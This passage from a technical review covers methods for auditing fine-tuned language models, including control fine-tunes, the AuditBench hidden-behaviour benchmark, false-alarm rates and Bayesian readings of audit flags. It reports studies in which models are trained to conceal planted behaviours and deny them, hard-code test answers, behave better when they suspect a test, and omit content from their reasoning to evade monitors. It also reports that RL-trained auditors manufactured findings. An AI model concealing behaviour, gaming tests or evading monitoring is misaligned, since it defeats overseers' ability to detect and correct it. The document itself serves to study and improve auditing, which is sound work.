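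Seawell and colleagues suggest that helpfulness data interfere with compassion because both involve ethical judgements, while programming uses largely separate parts of the model, but they didn't measure this. The helpfulness data may instead have made the model worse at answering questions in general. ANIMA includes control questions that test whether a model limits its concern to things that could plausibly feel. The score on these questions fell from 56% to 22% after helpfulness training but rose to 78% after programming training. A model that had lost only its compassion should not have become worse at them. The experiment had no third dataset, so it also can't show whether programming is unusually safe for values or helpfulness data unusually damaging.

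Reinforcement learning halved the original score, which further weakens the case for programming data. The two runs also used different reward models, so the gap between 30.3% and 15.4% may not be due to the subject of the prompts.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh found a less durable effect in their own experiment, which began with the instruction-tuned Llama. At first, a model trained on animal documents scored 76.8%, and one trained on compassionate question-and-answer examples scored 40.4%. After both were trained on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%. The documents' advantage had disappeared, but the second model's score had risen without any more training about animals, so part of the score must reflect something other than compassion, such as skill at answering questions. In another comparison, a model trained on documents about urban density scored 44.8%, against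 55.7% for one trained on animal welfare documents, so the animal content cannot be credited with the whole 55.7%.

Training on helpfulness examples from Dolly lowered compassion, and training on Dolly also weakened refusals in 18 of 21 fine-tunes. Programming data did not lower compassion in supervised training, but it weakened refusals in 15 of 21 fine-tunes. How well a disposition survives seems to depend on the disposition, the later data and the training method, so testing it is more reliable than judging by whether it was added or retained.

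### Sorting a disposition with four models

An investigator can combine these comparisons by testing four models on the same requests: the pretrained model (P), the starting model (S), the fine-tune (F) and a control (C). The control is the starting model after fine-tuning on harmless data, with a similar method, format and amount of training. The total change then splits into two parts:

F − S = (C − S) + (F − C)

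The first part, C − S, estimates the effect of fine-tuning in general, and the second, F − C, estimates the effect of the particular data or reward. S − P gives the effect of earlier post-training. These invented refusal rates show the main patterns.

| P | S | C | F | Most likely classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 62% | 61% | 62% | Retained, and present since pretraining |
| 20% | 95% | 94% | 95% | Retained from earlier post-training |
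| 20% | 95% | 70% | 71% | Weakened by fine-tuning in general |
| 20% | 95% | 94% | 40% | Weakened by the particular data or reward |
| 20% | 95% | 70% | 95% | Retained because the particular training protected it |
| 5% | 5% | 6% | 70% | Added by the particular data or reward |

In the fifth row, the fine-tune has the same refusal rate as the starting model, but ordinary fine-tuning would have lowered the rate by 25 points. The developer may have included safety examples to prevent that drop, a possibility that comparing only those two models would miss. In the last row, the four rates aren't enough to tell whether the refusals were the tuning target or a side effect, though the topics of the refused requests may help.

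The pretrained model needs careful prompting because it has no fixed way of answering a chat message. In one check, Pythia 12B, an older pretrained model, refused 13% of harmful requests when the prompt used plain labels for the user and assistant, but refused all of them when the prompt began by describing a helpful, polite assistant. The investigator should try several neutral formats and report the range. If the developer never released the pretrained model, the investigator can't tell the first two rows of the table apart, but can still use the other three models to identify what the latest fine-tune changed. If the fine-tune began directly from the pretrained model, P and S are the same model, and the control matters even more because training on harmless data alone may bring out refusals.

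All four models should also answer questions that test ability without involving the disposition, like ANIMA's control questions. These help distinguish a general loss of skill from a change in values. When refusals have weakened, frozen probes can show whether the model still separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Asking the model about its harmful answers, or adding a system prompt that tells it to refuse, can show which related dispositions remain.

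Choosing the control is the hardest step because the investigator doesn't know what the real training data looked like. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. After LoRA fine-tuning on Alpaca, it complied with 34%, 47% or 59%, depending on the seed, and after the same training on GSM8K it complied with 0.3% every time. Suppose an undocumented fine-tune of this model complies with 50%. The GSM8K controls would suggest that something in its data weakened refusals, and that the developer may have wanted this, but 50% is also within the range that harmless instruction data produced in the Alpaca controls. Using several kinds of control data, each with several seeds, would reveal when the conclusion depends on the control. If nothing else indicates which control is closer to the real training, the investigator can report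 that refusals weakened but not that the developer's data targeted them.

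## How much confidence the readings warrant

Trust in an auditing method should depend on how often it finds behaviours that models have and how often it reports behaviours they don't. Researchers can estimate both rates on models whose training they know, but most studies have measured only the first.

### From auditing games to AuditBench

In an auditing game, one group gives a model a hidden behaviour and another group tries to find it. Sheshadri and colleagues describe two games from 2025. In one, three of four human teams discovered that a model had an objective of reward hacking. In the other, chat access alone was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. Games with human players are hard to repeat, because players who have learned a model's hidden behaviour can't be tested on it again. Another research group therefore replaced the human teams with AI agents, but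 still used a single model.

AuditBench, released in February 2026, was a much larger test of such agents. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to play a fictional assistant called PRISM-4, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only with a particular subject or user. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

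The researchers instilled each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by transcript distillation and by synthetic document fine-tuning. They then trained the models not to confess. The milder method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the stronger one, KTO, also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. This produced 56 models, one for each combination of behaviour, instilling method and training against confession.

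The investigator agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and set its system prompt, and in most conditions it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
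|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with many prompts written by a second model | 58.0% |
| Sampling the user's side of the conversation, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor with preset scenarios | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

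Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without chat formatting. It suits models that learned their behaviour from documents. With the second model's help, it succeeded in more than 80% of runs on those models, whichever training against confession they had received. The gains on distilled models were modest and largely disappeared after KTO.

Tools that read or change activations, such as sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, helped mainly on models trained on synthetic documents with the milder training against confession. On those models, they raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made almost no difference on distilled models with the same milder training, and they lowered success by at least about 3.5 percentage points on both kinds of model after KTO. The success of later methods also depends on how the model was trained, since rank truncation worked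 far better on document-trained models.

Success was lowest on distilled models with KTO, averaging 22.2% across tools. Nine of the 12 added tools did worse there than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. An investigator with an undocumented model doesn't know which group it most resembles, so the overall 58% success rate is a poor estimate of their chance of success.

### What counted as success

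All these percentages are generous because each model gets ten guesses. Flattery, self-promotion and encouraging emotional attachment account for 12 of the 56 models, so an investigator who put those three on every list without examining any model could be right for about 21% of them. Such a list is harder to use in a real audit, because someone has to decide which of the ten guesses to believe, and nine may be wrong even when the list counts as a success.

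Other features of the test could make the agent look worse than it was. Sheshadri and colleagues didn't remove Llama's existing quirks, so an agent could report a real behaviour and get no credit because nobody had planted it. They also used a small investigator model and one main starting model. But the models' narrow training may have made their planted quirks unrealistically easy to detect.

The supposedly known answer about what a model was tuned toward can be wrong too. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) checked 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which Sheshadri and colleagues had made from Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their intended behaviour clearly enough to meet criteria set in advance. An auditor who found nothing in one of the other six might have been right. Researchers should confirm that the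 training worked before using a model organism to test a method.

### Why useful evidence went unused

Some tools produced good clues that the agent failed to turn into a correct guess. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

The agent often barely used the tool. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where that was available. When it could choose the first words of an answer, it often chose words the model would probably have written anyway. This explains why the same tools did much better when a second model supplied varied prompts automatically.

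Tools could also distract the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as an agent with chat alone, and in half of those runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Petri raised the number of successful runs from 17 to 41 out of 64 for models that defer to mistaken users, but lowered it from 60 to 37 for models with a hidden concern for animals. Steering towards honesty did more harm, because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

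Finally, the agent could have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible coding problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent called it sycophancy.

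Developers of auditing tools often test whether the output contains a clue to the known answer. Recognising such a clue is easier than finding the answer without knowing it, as it was with "chocolate" and the list of false beliefs in the Diff Mining test. A fairer measure is whether an investigator who doesn't know the answer does better with the tool than without it. Even then, a poor result for Haiku doesn't prove that the tool's output is useless, because a more capable agent might close part of the gap between recognising a clue and finding the answer.

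### Auditors that find too much

Every AuditBench model has a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark can't measure how often an auditor would wrongly flag a harmless model. This matters because an auditor that expects to find a problem can report one that isn't there.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to audit other models. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings looked. In another version, they gave it a yes-or-no reward on models whose system prompts contained a hidden behaviour. With both rewards, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or state conclusions they hadn't established, and some pressured the model they were auditing until it confessed.

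Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. They also made half the training targets harmless, which proved necessary to keep false alarms low. The resulting auditor scored 99.6 for avoiding false positives and 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for audit quality from the larger Claude Opus 4.6. It had learned to vary one part of a scenario at a time and record how the answers changed. The harmless targets had no planted behaviour, though. A fine-tune with accidental side effects is a harder case, because it does behave oddly even if nobody meant it to.

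A model's confession can also be a false alarm. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026), the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, which has no hidden behaviour, sometimes invented a goal when pressed to name one. The invented goals were often about keeping users engaged or promoting its fictional developer. A judge counted 9% of the answers as confessions to seeking emotional attachment and 6.5% as confessions to self-promotion. If a fine-tuned model confesses to either at a similar rate, that is not evidence that it was tuned toward that goal.

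### The chance that a flag is right

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) tested an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 by having it audit eight malicious fine-tunes and five harmless ones 20 times each. The agent gave a risk score from 0 to 10 in each audit, and a cut-off on that score determined which audits were flagged. With all its tools, the agent flagged 56.2% of the audits of malicious models at a false-positive rate of 1%.

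What a flag means also depends on how common malicious fine-tunes are. If π is the share of fine-tunes that are malicious, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | flag) = dπ / [dπ + f(1 − π)]

P(malicious | no flag) = (1 − d)π / [(1 − d)π + (1 − f)(1 − π)]

Suppose 100 of 10,000 fine-tunes are malicious, and the auditor flags 56 of them along with 99 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Only 56 of the 155 flagged models, or 36%, are malicious. Among the 9,845 models without a flag, 44 are malicious, so a clean result lowers the chance that a model is malicious from 1% to about 0.4%. If one fine-tune in ten were malicious, with the same error rates, a flagged model would have an 86% chance of being malicious, and an unflagged one would still have about a 5% chance.

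The 56.2% figure won't apply to most people who receive an undocumented model, because the agent that achieved it could read the training data. The table shows results with less evidence, with the false-positive rate held at 1%.

| Evidence the auditor had | Detection rate | Chance after a flag, if 1 in 100 is malicious | Chance after a flag, if 1 in 10 is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to its own questions from both models | 1.4% | 1.4% | 13% |
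| A standard set of harmful requests | 19.4% | 16% | 68% |
| All tools, including the training data | 56.2% | 36% | 86% |

When the agent could only question the model, its flags were almost worthless as evidence of malicious fine-tuning. Egler and colleagues had chosen malicious fine-tunes that were hard to detect, and the agent often learned what to ask by reading the training data. The result suggests that a short conversation is a poor defence against a developer who has tried to avoid detection, though questioning may still reveal ordinary changes in behaviour.

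The false-positive rate is also uncertain. The 1% figure comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so it represents about one false alarm. Even if the audits were independent, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. In that case, if one fine-tune in 100 is malicious, a flagged one would have a 10% chance of being malicious instead of 36%. With a cut-off strict enough to avoid the one false alarm, the same set of tools would have detected only 6.2% of malicious fine-tunes. A smaller set of tools was less sensitive to the cut-off, detecting 45.3% with no false alarms and 47.7% at the 1% rate. It may be the safer choice for a new collection of models, although its peak result was lower.

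Egler and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to real weaknesses that harmless fine-tuning had introduced by accident. In such cases, the auditor could correctly detect that a model had become less safe but mistakenly conclude that someone had intended this.

### Rare triggers and concealment

A long test can miss a behaviour that depends on a trigger. If one ordinary prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, an investigator who sends 10,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including it. If the trigger is an arbitrary password, sending more ordinary prompts will hardly help.

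Kane and colleagues tested whether ten techniques could bring out hidden behaviour in five models that misbehaved only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review their answers. One model, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers in that situation. Each had a matching control model that behaved well in every case. The researchers collected 100 answers per technique from each model. The five models showed their hidden behaviour at rates indistinguishable from those of the controls.

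Their alternative is to measure how easily a model learns the suspected behaviour. The investigator briefly trains a copy of the model on open examples of that behaviour, but lets only a small share p of the trainable numbers change. A judge scores how strongly the copy shows the behaviour afterwards, and the investigator divides this by the score after training with no such limit:

R = score with share p / score with all trainable numbers

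If the model already has the behaviour in some situations, a small change may be enough to spread it to others, and R will be high. The method separated all five models from their controls. It also worked on a behaviour nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B claim to have run code when it hadn't, but none that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. With p at 5%, R was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0 for the other two behaviours.

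This test can detect a behaviour without the trigger, but the investigator must already suspect the behaviour and have examples of it. A positive result doesn't reveal the trigger. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often the test misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm, so nobody can yet apply Bayes' rule to its results.

A model may also have learned to give misleading answers to an auditor's questions. Prasanna and colleagues tried to get around this by training the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B to imitate AuditBench models' answers to everyday requests, then questioning the resulting "student" models. Under the most direct questioning, the original models confessed in 22% of answers on average, and the students in 65%. The students' figure is the highest from any checkpoint, which favours them, but students trained the same way from a harmless teacher almost never confessed to 12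 of the 14 behaviours. The students seem to have learned about the behaviour more readily than they learned to hide it.

The gain was much smaller when the teachers had been trained with KTO. Those models almost never confessed, and Prasanna and colleagues think they may have lost much of their knowledge of their own behaviour. If so, their denials weren't concealment in the usual sense. A denial can come from a model that doesn't have the behaviour, one that has learned to hide it, or one that has it but can't describe it, and telling these apart requires testing the behaviour itself.

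### Awareness of being tested

A model can also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models before release, examined this in December 2026. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

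According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs in one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it tried could reliably tell its test scenarios from real use when asked to.

A model can suspect it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an attempt by Anthropic to measure the link between suspicion and behaviour using readings of the model's internal state. The readings connected awareness of a test to a particular choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic said little about how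 large the effect on behaviour was, or whether it made the model look better or worse.

A direct way to find out is to add or remove a sentence about testing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) did this on a task that tempted models to cheat. The added sentence said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
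|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 23 points less than the older one without the sentence in the prompt and 46 points less with it, so testing only with the sentence would have doubled the apparent improvement. The same error could affect a comparison between a fine-tuned model and its starting model, because using identical prompts won't cancel the effect if fine-tuning makes a model better at recognising tests. peralice calls the result very tentative. A typical change of wording may also matter less, since peralice chose this sentence because it had made the most telling difference in earlier work.

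Knowing it is being tested doesn't always make a model look safer either. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. Investigators therefore can't correct for awareness by assuming that models always behave worse in real use than in tests. They need to vary what the prompt suggests about the test and compare the results with real use where they can.

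Reading the reasoning trace is becoming a weaker check on whether a model has noticed that it is being tested. AISI estimated the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model could solve without writing any working, measured by how long a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技 reports about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra and at most six minutes for the earlier models tested. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over very long traces. A trace that doesn't mention the test therefore can't show that the model hadn't noticed it.

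### Grading the claims

The same reading can be good evidence for one claim about a model and nearly irrelevant to another. In the table, "cause" means that the particular data or reward, rather than fine-tuning in general, produced a change. The grades are a judgement based on the studies so far.

| Evidence | Topic of the data | Changed behaviour | Cause | Intention | Absence of a behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
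| Both models' answers to the same prompts | Weak | Strong | Weak | Weak | Only on similar prompts |
| Reasoning traces | Weak | Moderate, if actions agree | Weak | Weak | Very weak |
| Token probabilities and activation differences | Strong for narrow training | A lead to test | Weak | None | Weak |
| Weight difference | Moderate, with reference fine-tunes | A lead to test | Weak | None | Strong only if ΔW is zero |
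| The model's account of itself | A lead to test | A lead to test | Very weak | Very weak | Very weak |
| Control fine-tunes with several seeds | Moderate | Strong | Strong, if the controls are suitable | Weak | Weak |
| Training data and the developer's records | Strong | Weak until tested | Moderate | Strong, if reliable | Weak |

Claims about the topic of the fine-tuning data are the easiest to support without seeing the data. If tokens about baking appear in the readings from a fine-tuned model but not in those from controls tuned on other subjects, the data probably included baking, though perhaps not much of it.

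Anyone claiming that fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour needs answers from both the original and fine-tuned models, and should state the conditions under which they were collected. A few hundred answers can support the claim that the fine-tuned model complies with more of these harmful requests in English, without a system prompt. The claim that it "is less safe" is broader and covers many situations that the investigator hasn't tried.

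Claiming that particular training examples caused an observed trait requires a comparison with control models fine-tuned without them. Even with these controls, other datasets could have produced the same trait. Examining the developer's actual data makes the claim stronger, especially if fine-tuning again with the suspected examples removed or replaced changes the result.

Evidence of what a developer intended has to come from documents or people, such as a written specification, the reward used in training or messages between developers. The weights can at most make an innocent explanation less likely, for example if a behaviour appears only after an elaborate password. The developer may also have copied the training examples from someone else without noticing what they contained.

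The absence of a behaviour is the hardest claim to support with tests alone. If none of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts brings out a behaviour, its rate on prompts of that kind is below about 0.1%, with 95% confidence. This limit, roughly 3/n for n prompts, does not apply to behaviour set off by a trigger that such prompts never contain. An audit that finds nothing is stronger evidence of absence when its method has a higher detection rate. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a method that never raises false alarms and finds the behaviour 58% of the time when it is present. Finding nothing lowers the chance to 30%. If the method's detection rate is only 22%, the chance falls to 44%.

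### When methods agree

A conclusion deserves more confidence when two methods support it than when one does, if the methods tend to make different mistakes. Suppose each method flags 50% of models with a behaviour and 5% of models without it. One flag multiplies the odds that the behaviour is present by 10, because 50% is ten times 5%. If the methods' errors are independent, both will flag 25% of the models with the behaviour and 0.25% of those without it, so two flags multiply the odds by 100. From a starting chance of 10%, one flag raises the probability to 53% and two raise it to 92%.

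But suppose the methods usually react to the same features, and both flag 40% of models with the behaviour and 4% of those without it. Agreement then multiplies the odds by only 10, the same as one flag, so the probability stays at 53%. Researchers can measure this overlap by running both methods on harmless fine-tunes and counting how often both wrongly flag the same model.

Errors shared by several methods are easy to overlook. If the investigator has the wrong starting model, the refusal comparison, Diff Mining, activation differences and ΔW will all be wrong. Two descriptions of changed behaviour may depend on the same language-model judge. Diff Mining and the Activation Difference Lens both detect a model's constant bias towards its training topic, so if both produce tokens about cakes, the second result mostly confirms that the first wasn't a calculation error.

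Repeating an audit with the same agent has a similar limit. In the example where one fine-tune in 100 was malicious, a second independent flag would raise the chance that the flagged fine-tune is malicious from 36% to 97%. But two flags from the same agent may not be independent. If a harmless fine-tune has a real but accidental weakness, the agent would find it each time and could easily flag the fine-tune twice.

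A reading is better supported when methods that depend on different facts about the model agree on it. Kane and colleagues argue that measuring how easily a model learns a behaviour is useful partly because it works differently from prompting or reading activations. If a behaviour suggested by this learning test also appears in fresh answers from the fine-tuned model but not in answers from its starting model, the test result is less likely to be a mistake.

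Results from one method can also help an auditor decide what to test with another. In AuditBench, the agent with chat alone identified one document-trained model's hidden bias against AI regulation in one of 16 runs. When it also had a sparse autoencoder, it noticed features about AI governance, asked the model about AI policy, and identified the bias in eight. The features influenced its questions, but the model's answers were new evidence.

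Methods that rarely agree can still be worth combining when they find different behaviours. Petri was better at finding deference to mistaken users, and ordinary chat was better at finding the concern for animals. However, a behaviour found with only one method still needs a separate test.
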